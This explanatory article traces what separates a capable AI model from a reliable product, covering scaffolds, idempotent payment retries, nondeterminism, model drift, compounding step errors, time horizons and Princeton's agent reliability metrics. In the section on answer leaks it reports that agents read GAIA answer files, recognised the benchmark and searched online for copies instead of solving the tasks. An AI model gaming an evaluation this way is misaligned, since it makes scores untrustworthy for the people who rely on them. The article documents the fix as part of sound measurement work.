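# From capable AI model to dependable product: reliability, integration, testing and skills

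## What lies between a model and a product

A generative AI model is a trained network that turns an input, usually text, into text, code or some other output. Almost all users use it through a product that combines the model with instructions, data, ordinary software, an interface, checks and support. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model can score very well on benchmarks even if a product built on it works badly in production, meaning live use by real users rather than a demonstration or pilot.

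The scaffold is the software directly around the model, which supplies its instructions, tools and memory and passes on its output. Many papers from 2026 use "harness" for much the same thing. An agent is a system in which a model takes several steps to finish a task, using tools such as search, databases or code. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents and summarized an agent as a model plus a harness. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* divides an agent into model, tools and instructions. It often refers to customer refunds, a good example because the task ends with a payment.

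### One refund from start to finish

An online shoe shop might use an assistant to answer refund questions. A customer has ordered two pairs of boots at £40 each. One pair arrived with a split sole, and she writes to ask for a refund on that pair.

The scaffold puts the shop's standing instructions in front of her message before sending it to the model. These instructions say what the assistant is for, what tone to take and what it may not promise. *Customer support agent*, Anthropic's guide to building a similar assistant for an invented car insurer, writes them in separate blocks so that developers can adjust one at a time. Even an edit that looks harmless can do damage. If somebody at the shop adds a line asking for shorter answers, the assistant may stop mentioning that the customer has to post the boots back first. In April 2026, an instruction to be less wordy, combined with other changes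 to the instructions, made Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, write worse code. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days.

The model also needs the shop's refund policy, which was either missing from its training data or included only as an old copy. A search component finds the passages that fit the customer's message, and the scaffold places them in the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search index still holds last year's policy, the model will accurately describe to the customer rules that the shop has dropped.

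The scaffold then sends the instructions, policy passages, conversation so far and list of available tools to the supplier's servers. This is the model call, and it returns either a reply for the customer or a structured request to use a tool. Failures at this step can still come from the software around the model. For example, systems cap the length of a response, and a response that hits the cap is cut off. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found one coding scaffold 8 to 9 points behind two others running the same model, and linked the gap to cut-off responses that it did not continue.

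A model cannot move money. It outputs a request, such as a partial refund of £40 on an order, and the scaffold turns that into a tool call, a message to the payment company's system. If the connection drops before the answer arrives, the payment company may have sent the £40 or may never have received the request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that restoring the connection does not show which happened. If the scaffold tries again, the customer may be refunded £80. Afterpay's *Idempotent Requests* singles out partial refunds as the case where a retry must not go through as a separate refund.

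The established remedy is for the scaffold to attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to the operation and send the same key with every attempt, so that the payment system recognises a repeat. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours; after that, it tells developers to stop retrying and find out what happened. In an agent, the scaffold may pass the error back to the model, which may reasonably request the refund again. If the scaffold treats this request as a new operation, it will assign a new key, and the payment system will not recognise the repeat.

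An output check screens the reply before it is sent, using fixed rules or a second model. OpenAI's guide lists a personal data filter as one such check. A crude filter might mistake the order number for a phone number and block the message confirming the refund, so the customer hears nothing and writes in again.

Some cases should go to a person. OpenAI names two triggers: the agent has failed too many times, or the action is sensitive or hard to undo, such as a large refund. Even if the model flags a case correctly, the hand-over fails if the scaffold puts it in a queue that nobody reads at weekends.

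The system logs what happens at every step. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, calls for a record of every model call with its full input and output. If a shop stores only the final reply and a customer disputes a refund a month later, nobody can see which policy text the model was given, or tell whether the error came from the search or the model.

### What it would mean for the assistant to work

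Capability is what a model can do at least some of the time under test conditions. If the model read the right policy, arrived at £40 and produced a valid refund request in one trial run, it has the capability. Reliability requires the system to behave correctly each time, including when the message is misspelt or the boots were a gift, and any failures to be foreseeable and limited in harm. Researchers formally measure consistency by running the same task many times, but the limit on harm is partly a design choice. If two assistants make the same number of mistakes but only one needs a person's approval to pay out more than £50, that one is more reliable.

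A reliable assistant is useful only if it leaves the shop and its customers better off. A reliable refund assistant does little good if most people who write in want to know where their parcel is, or if staff re-check every case and spend as long on it as before. Anthropic's guide sets separate targets for the assistant's tasks and for the business. A team could meet every task target, such as 95% accuracy in passing cases to a person, and still miss the business targets, such as resolving 70 to 80% of enquiries without a person's help.

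It also matters a lot whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. If someone does, the use is augmentation; otherwise, it is automation. The difference in code can be tiny. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a tool for cancelling orders pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the action. If an assistant proposes a wrong £40 refund, a clerk can reject it in a few seconds during such a pause, but without one the shop loses the money. Good results from a supervised assistant are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform unsupervised. Many products mix the two approaches, for example by paying small refunds automatically and holding large ones for approval.

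### Why a model is unlike other components

A payment library in a shop's code returns the same result for the same input, comes with documentation of what it should do, and stays at one version until the shop upgrades it. A rented model offers much weaker guarantees on all three points.

A model can give different answers to the same request because it normally picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The answers can still differ when a parameter called temperature is set to zero, which developers long assumed would prevent this. In September 2025 Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a thousand identical requests for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different answers at this setting. All thousand answers began with the same 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as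 "New York City".

The answers vary because servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding, so a customer's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. Rewritten routines made all thousand answers identical, which shows that the variation is not inherent in the model, but in a speed test on a smaller model they took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. The shop rents its model, so it cannot choose the routines. It may not be able to set the temperature either, since according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company removed that setting from the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026. Even identical answers to identical questions would be of limited help, because customers phrase the same question in different ways.

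The model also comes without a written specification, a statement of which outputs are correct for which inputs. Dingler argues that developers have to write their own, and that these can only be partial and statistical. For the shop, a specification might require the model to get the amount right in at least 99% of 500 past refund cases. This target is useful, but it doesn't cover cases unlike those 500. Checking it also costs money on every run, whereas ordinary software tests cost almost nothing, and Dingler thinks this is why so many teams skip it.

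With an ordinary software library, the developer decides whether to adopt each new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that model suppliers can alter the model, its safety policies or the servers behind an unchanged address. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates two cases. In "version drift", the supplier keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for example through new default settings. In "product drift", the supplier replaces or removes the model behind the name.

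In the best-known measurement, GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

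Silent changes to models are a real risk, though most services in one sample showed none for months. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, spread over 29 of the services. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host, and where a user might have expected more stability.

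Retirement is easier to notice and harder to avoid. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after the date in the model's name. OpenAI normally promises six months' notice for its general models and will shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Both companies tell customers to test the replacement first, so a shop that built its assistant in 2025 and considered it finished has to test again.

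### Where the gap might lie

The idea that the model is only a small part of the product is older than chatbots. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), who were engineers at Google, argued that systems that rank, classify and predict are quick to build but expensive to maintain. They wrote that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which gets data into and out of the model. Under their principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything", altering one input may shift the influence of all the others, so even an improvement upstream can do harm downstream. They were drawing on experience, and the 5% was an illustration, not a measurement.

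In 2015, a company typically trained its own model on its own data. The shoe shop instead rents a general generative model and steers it with written instructions. Those instructions are now part of the software, and a risky part because, as Dingler observes, plain language looks self-explanatory even when nobody remembers why a line is there. The output of an agent's model can also trigger a refund, whereas an older model returned a score. The glue code, however, can shrink. Barbaste and colleagues describe a coding scaffold of roughly 100 lines with benchmark results in the same range as systems a thousand times its size. The scores are self-reported and come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough. In Barbaste and colleagues' reading, the larger systems mostly add safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extension.

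How much of the gap between a good model and a good product lies in the model, how much in the engineering around it, and how much in the organisation that uses it? *Why Most AI Failures Are Systems Failures, Not Model Failures* (Vardhan, 2026) offers no data for the claim in its title. An incident at Anthropic fits that claim, though one incident cannot show that it holds for most failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product, made while the model's weights stayed the same.

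Results from benchmarks that keep the model fixed and change the scaffold seem at first to conflict. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% on a set of coding tasks in one scaffold and 55.4% in another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used a customer-service benchmark, which is much closer to the refund assistant, and found that changing the scaffold moved one model's result by 4 tasks out of 15, but chance variation between runs was of similar size.

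To account for that variation, Liu and Han repeated runs with nothing changed when they tested seven models in three scaffolds. On the hardest coding tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same setup. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of the variation in outcomes to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold, but it covers only three models, all run at their highest setting.

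These results are probably compatible. Liu and Han compared mature scaffolds that thousands of developers already use, and the choice among those seems to matter little on average. They also cite a study in which a single scaffold scored 19.1% when barely connected to the benchmark and 73.4% when connected properly. For a shop building its first refund assistant, connecting a scaffold poorly is a bigger risk than picking the second-best mature one. No coding benchmark measures the third part of the question, whether anyone at the shop updates the policy or reads the weekend queue.

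That is why it makes sense to consider each kind of evidence separately. Suppose the assistant refunds a customer twice. A benchmark cannot reveal the fault if its simulated payment system never drops a connection. Someone studying the code could find the fault but not learn how many customers it affects. In a randomised trial, the average result would hide it. A published failure report would describe it in detail but leave out the thousands of refunds that went through correctly. A manager answering a survey about what the company gains from AI may never have heard of it.

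## How small error rates add up over many steps and many uses

The shoe shop's refund went through about six steps, from assembling the instructions to checking the reply. If each step goes right 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, the whole refund goes right about 94% of the time. In general, n independent steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability p^n. The loss is small over six steps, but agents often take far more. Over a hundred steps at 99% each, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising each step to 99.9% increases that chance to 0.999^100, or about 90%.

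### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard. If they aren't, the weakest step matters most. If each of a hundred steps succeeds 99.5% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 61% of the time. If 99 steps are perfect and one succeeds half the time, the average per step is the same, but the whole task succeeds only 50% of the time. The second case is easier to fix, though, because the team has only one step to work on.

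The calculation also assumes that no mistake gets repaired. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of success over a hundred steps rises from 37% to 90%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, reviewed failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely than an early GPT-4 to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating it. Some mistakes can't be repaired, however, such as a refund that has gone to the wrong customer.

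The assumption that matters most is that errors at different steps are independent. Without it, a task of a hundred steps that each succeed 99% of the time could succeed anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. If the shop's search index breaks on 1% of days, and every step goes wrong on those days and no others, the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. If no two errors ever fall in the same run, each run contains exactly one error, which can be enough to spoil it.

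In practice the formula fits fairly well, at least on artificial tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of generated tasks over 10,664 agent runs. Geometric decay, the shape of p^n, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some critical length and then dropping. A team that tests only short tasks would miss this drop.

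### Two agents with the same accuracy

Errors also accumulate when an agent repeats the same kind of task many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

A steady agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and fails the rest has 80% accuracy, and so does an erratic agent that solves each task 80% of the time. But the steady agent's pass^5, the chance that it solves a task on all five attempts, is also 80% because its results never change, while the erratic agent's is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

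Suppose the 100 tasks are types of enquiry that a shop receives every week. After a few trial runs, the shop knows which 20 types the steady agent gets wrong, so it can give those to staff and let the agent handle the rest unchecked. The erratic agent will get one answer in five wrong whichever types it handles, so somebody has to check all its answers. The steady agent is easier to use only if the shop can recognise the 20 problem types when they arrive.

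The erratic agent's one advantage is its pass@5 of 99.97%, against 80% for the steady agent. This makes it the better choice wherever results can be checked easily and reliably. A programmer with good automated tests can run it until something passes, but a refund can't be retried this way because the money leaves on the first attempt.

Real agents fall somewhere between failing at random and always failing the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, average accuracy is 50% and pass^5, the chance of solving a task on all five attempts, is about 34%. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task, pass^5 would be about 3%. So raising an agent's average accuracy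 to the power of k can badly understate its chance of succeeding on all k attempts.

To measure pass^k, a team runs each task n times, counts the y successes, and calculates the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate gives 56%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general formula, which divides the number of ways to choose k successes from y by the number of ways to choose k runs from n.

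### Half-lives and time horizons

Steps are hard to count in open-ended work, so METR measures task length by human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's data, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard in survival analysis, for each minute a human would need for the task. Under this model, the success rate falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with half-life H completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/H), which is p^n with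 minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The horizon for any other success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life, or 50% horizon. The factor is 0.32 for 80% and 0.0145 for 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Under constant hazard, a model with a 27-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of roughly 9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 24 minutes.

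METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts, and the gap is large for the most recent of the four AI models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, those for o3 and GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (2025), which relays METR's results, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
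|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min |

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, but Ord's model predicts a third. If the one-tenth ratio applied to the 27-hour figure, the 80% horizon would be under 3 hours instead of 9.

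Some of this gap comes from the way METR draws its curve. METR puts the horizon for success rate p at h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. The curve implies near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail those, which makes the fitted curve shallower. That pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes were that large for Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be close to Ord's third.

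There are also few data on the longest tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The 99% horizon depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. With β set to match Opus 4.6's two measured horizons, METR's formula gives about 20 seconds, whereas constant hazard gives about 10 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 24-minute figure above is therefore only an illustration of the arithmetic. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that, on METR's earlier tasks, difficulty for AI hardly changes as human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If success barely varies over that range, a horizon of 24 minutes is hard to distinguish from one of 5.

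Differences in difficulty between tasks would also produce a low ratio. Suppose the agent's half-life is 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. The 50% horizon for the mixture is then about 3 hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22, even though the hazard is constant within every task. The agent's hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer because the hard tasks cause failures early, and nearly all the long tasks it solves are of the easy kind.

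In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded from later analyses that hazard rates probably fall as a task goes on. That would mean an agent deep into a long task is less likely to fail at its next step than one just starting. Zhao proves that the usual horizon curves cannot show this, however well METR measures them, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Ord had raised that possibility himself in a 2025 footnote.

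Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, if runs are independent, and if long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard as short ones, then succeeding four times at one task is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long. Requiring four successes out of four should therefore make the 50% horizon four times shorter. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it became only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which implies that the hazard rises during a task if the other two assumptions hold. Zhao's own tests on METR's older data agree for all five leading models, but on the newer data the answer depends on how METR obtained the human times. The result could also arise because longer tasks are harder per minute, or because repeated runs share faults and so agree more often than independent runs would. Ord's original constant-hazard model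 is still a fair first guess, mainly because nobody has established which way it is wrong.

The type of task probably matters more than any of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at work that the company's own researchers delegate to agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours without help. A half-life of 27 hours predicts a success rate of 90% to 95% on tasks of that length, while 46% corresponds to a half-life of under 3 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. That is a commentator's rough reconstruction, and the agents in the two datasets may differ, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising because METR's tasks are self-contained and have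 answers that software can score, unlike most office work.

### When it pays to have a person check

METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they are easy to split among many people or AI calls working in parallel. Refunds are also separate jobs, and one wrong refund does not affect the others. An assistant that is right 99% of the time will get about 100 of 10,000 refunds wrong, and its chance of getting all 10,000 right is practically zero. No shop needs a perfect record, but it does need to know what the errors cost and whether preventing them would cost less.

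Suppose a correct output is worth $10 to a company and an undetected error costs $200. A reviewer costs $4 per case, catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct output. A caught error earns nothing but causes no loss. At 95% accuracy, the average case without review brings in $9.50 from correct outputs and loses $10 to errors, for a net loss of $0.50. With review, errors cost only $1 and the reviewer costs $4, for a net gain of $4.50.

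| Accuracy | Average per case without review | Average per case with review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −$0.50 | $4.50 |
| 97.8% | $5.33 | $5.33 |
| 99% | $7.90 | $5.70 |

Review saves $180 for each error that occurs (90% of $200) and costs $4 per case, so it pays when more than 4 in 180 cases, or 2.2%, are wrong. The $10 doesn't affect this threshold, because the company earns it on correct outputs with or without review. If an undetected error cost $2,000, review would pay at any error rate above 0.22%. At 99.9% accuracy per step, with independent steps, an agent's overall accuracy falls below 97.8% beyond 22 steps, so the same agent can be safe to leave unreviewed on short cases but need a reviewer on long ones.

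Review is less valuable when an agent corrects some of its own mistakes. If an agent that is 95% accurate fixes half its errors at no cost, its accuracy rises to 97.5%, and review is then worth only 50 cents more per case than no review.

The 90% catch rate is the least reliable number here. A reviewer who sees only correct outputs all morning may stop reading closely, and at a 50% catch rate, review is worthwhile only when more than 4% of cases are wrong. If the reviewer is a second model, it may miss the same kinds of errors as the first. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes a similar point about the tests that developers run on agents. Stages that lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal leave 42% if the losses are independent, but that figure is too optimistic when the stages use models from one supplier with the same biases.

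When errors occur together, the averages in the table stay the same, but a cheaper kind of review becomes possible. Suppose the product handles 500 cases a day and makes no errors except on one day in a hundred, when a faulty index spoils every case. Accuracy is 99%, so by the table's figures review isn't worth the money, and the bad day costs $100,000. A clerk who checks the first ten cases each morning would almost certainly notice the problem and could stop the system before it handled the other 490. This check costs 8 cents per case, spread over all 500, and raises the average per case from $7.90 to about $9.80.

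Differences in difficulty help in much the same way. An agent with 95% accuracy might face 80% easy cases, which it gets right 99.5% of the time, and 20% hard ones, which it gets right 77% of the time. Reviewing only the hard cases brings in $6.98 per case on average, compared with $4.50 for reviewing everything. Even with review, the hard cases lose 90 cents each, so the company would do better not to give them to the agent. This requires a person or system that can tell hard cases from easy ones beforehand. If an agent's errors are spread evenly across its cases, as the erratic agent's are, the company can't single out riskier cases for review, and $4.50 per case is the best it can do.

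## Experiments that run the same task many times

A benchmark that runs each task once can give a score of 80% both to an agent that passes the same tasks every time and to one whose results change from run to run. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, repeats its tasks and reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. *Benchmarking AI agents*, by Sierra, the company that built τ-bench, lists consistency across millions of conversations among the things a business needs from an agent. In early results, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), agents that succeeded on 60% of single attempts could be consistent across repeated attempts only 25% of the time. Repeating a task tests only part of an agent's reliability, because customers also phrase the same request differently and payment systems go down.

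In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tried to measure all of this at once. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their February preprint covered 14 models. The final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML, adds newer models, corrects a formula and fixes several leaks of benchmark answers.

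### Four dimensions from safety engineering

The Princeton group compared standards in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields, which don't certify a system on its average success rate, and found the same four concerns in all of them. Consistency means the same behaviour under the same conditions. US aviation rules, for example, require flight-critical software to run deterministically. Robustness means coping when conditions get worse, which is why aircraft sensors must pass tests in extreme temperatures and vibration. Predictability means knowing when the system is likely to fail, and nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures to find this out. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, means limiting the harm when something does fail, and aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

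Reliability engineers use a stricter definition, the probability that a system runs without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can apply it to agents yet, because there is no agreed list of the requests an agent will receive, or even agreement on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent can change a booking correctly but skip the identity check it should have done first. Their scores are a substitute for that probability, so a shop can't convert a reliability of 0.85 into a number of wrong refunds per month.

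### The twelve measures

Four measures cover consistency. One of them, outcome consistency, is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

Two more metrics compare the agent's steps. Suppose the refund assistant looks up the order, reads the policy and pays on one run, but reads the policy before looking up the order on the next. Distributional trajectory consistency compares the mix of actions, which is identical, so it is 1. Sequential trajectory consistency counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Here it takes two edits for a sequence of three steps, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Resource consistency measures how much the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs. It equals exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the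 mean, averaged over the resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61.

Each of the three robustness measures is an agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. The disturbances are technical faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

The predictability measures use the confidence that the agent states after each task. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with tasks grouped by stated confidence. Discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If an assistant states 90% and 70% confidence for two correct refunds, and 80% and 60% for two wrong ones, the correct refund ranks higher in three of the four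 pairs, for a score of 0.75. An assistant that says 80% every time and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and its confidence can't help a clerk decide which refunds to check. The Brier score combines both qualities and is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

The two safety measures rely on GPT-4o, which grades the log of each run. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule. The harm score covers only runs with a violation and is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. These bands are lenient, because the grader is instructed to rate an exposure of personal data as high severity, but the formula counts scores in that range as medium.

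The overall reliability score is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. It excludes safety because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

### What the agents had to do

GAIA consists of questions that are easy for people but take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and running a calculation. The study used 165 of them. Software marks the answers by exact match, and people typically get more than 90% right.

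In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change bookings. It succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks, so the Princeton group kept only the other 26. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some of the excluded tasks had answer keys that required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, and some involved dates already in the past.

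According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the supplier allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five casual versions of every instruction, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For the format test, software renamed fields (flight_number became flightNumber) and changed 14:00 to 2:00 PM. For the fault test, the software interrupted 20% of tool calls with timeouts, server errors and similar faults.

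That 20% overstates the difficulty. In the paper's pseudocode, the fault-injecting software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent receives an error on about 2% of its calls.

### Four successes out of five, scored as zero

If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and its outcome consistency on that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The February preprint's formula gave it 0. That formula divided the variance of the runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But it used an estimator meant for inferring a population's variance from a sample, which multiplies the observed variance by K/(K − 1) for K runs, or 1.25 for five. Four successes in five therefore gave a ratio of 0.20/0.16 = 1.25 and a score of −0.25,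 which the code clipped to 0. Every other task on which the five runs disagreed also scored 0. Four readers independently reported the mistake.

The Princeton group's live results page, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, attributes the problem to the estimator, but that is only part of the cause. With the plain variance, the ratio would have been exactly 1 for every task with both passes and failures, so the score would still have been 0. The new formula fixes this by also changing the denominator to 0.25, the largest variance any pass/fail task can have, which gives 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

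So the preprint's outcome consistency actually measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That share is useful, but it isn't what the preprint was meant to measure. *New Paper*, the blog post on the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gives a range of 30% to 75%, which isn't comparable with the tracker's current 0.55 to 0.87.

The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its runs sometimes agree by luck, which raises its average score to 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three. This matters because the tracker's current τ-bench results are consistent with three runs per task, not the paper's five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three per task), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five per task) gives 79.5%.

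### Answers within reach

The software that ran GAIA had let agents get at the answers. Each task's file held both the question and the correct answer, and although the agent was given only the question, it could open the folder. Attachments had the benchmark's name in their file paths, so the agent could tell that it was taking a known test. In many cases agents also went straight to websites that host copies of GAIA. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier paper from Princeton, had already reported agents searching for a benchmark online instead of solving the task. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* records a leak in τ-bench too. In December 2025 the group withdrew one agent's results because the agent's worked examples came from the test itself.

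For the final version, the group removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked common sites that host copies. It also fixed faults that had held agents back, including a missing component that made every task with an Excel file fail. Both kinds of problem probably distorted consistency as well as accuracy, because copied answers are right on every run and impossible tasks fail on every run.

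### More accurate agents are not always more reliable

In the tracker's ranking, which averages both benchmarks, the most reliable agent scores 0.87 but is fourth for accuracy, at 74.6%. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, is third for reliability. That agent's discrimination is 0.54, so sending its least confident cases to a clerk would catch barely more errors than sending the same number at random. Lower down, an agent with 52.8% accuracy scores 0.73 for reliability, while one with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76. On GAIA alone, an agent that gets 25.7% of answers right scores 0.82 for reliability and GPT-5.5 scores 0.79, though few buyers would prefer that agent to GPT-5.5, which gets 62.8% right.

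The table shows three of the fifteen agents. The τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The GAIA figures come from Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
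| τ-bench: discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. In the paper's plots, declining the τ-bench tasks an agent was least confident about hardly raised accuracy for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain.

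Rewording the instructions lowers accuracy more than technical faults do. Eight of the 15 agents score 1.00 for robustness to faults, but none scores above 0.96 for robustness to rewording. GAIA's top-ranked agent scores 0.77 for rewording, so its accuracy falls from 68.5% to about 53% when questions are phrased casually. The drop is usually smaller on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a misread airline request still leads to one of a few possible actions, while a misread research question can lead the agent to search for something else entirely.

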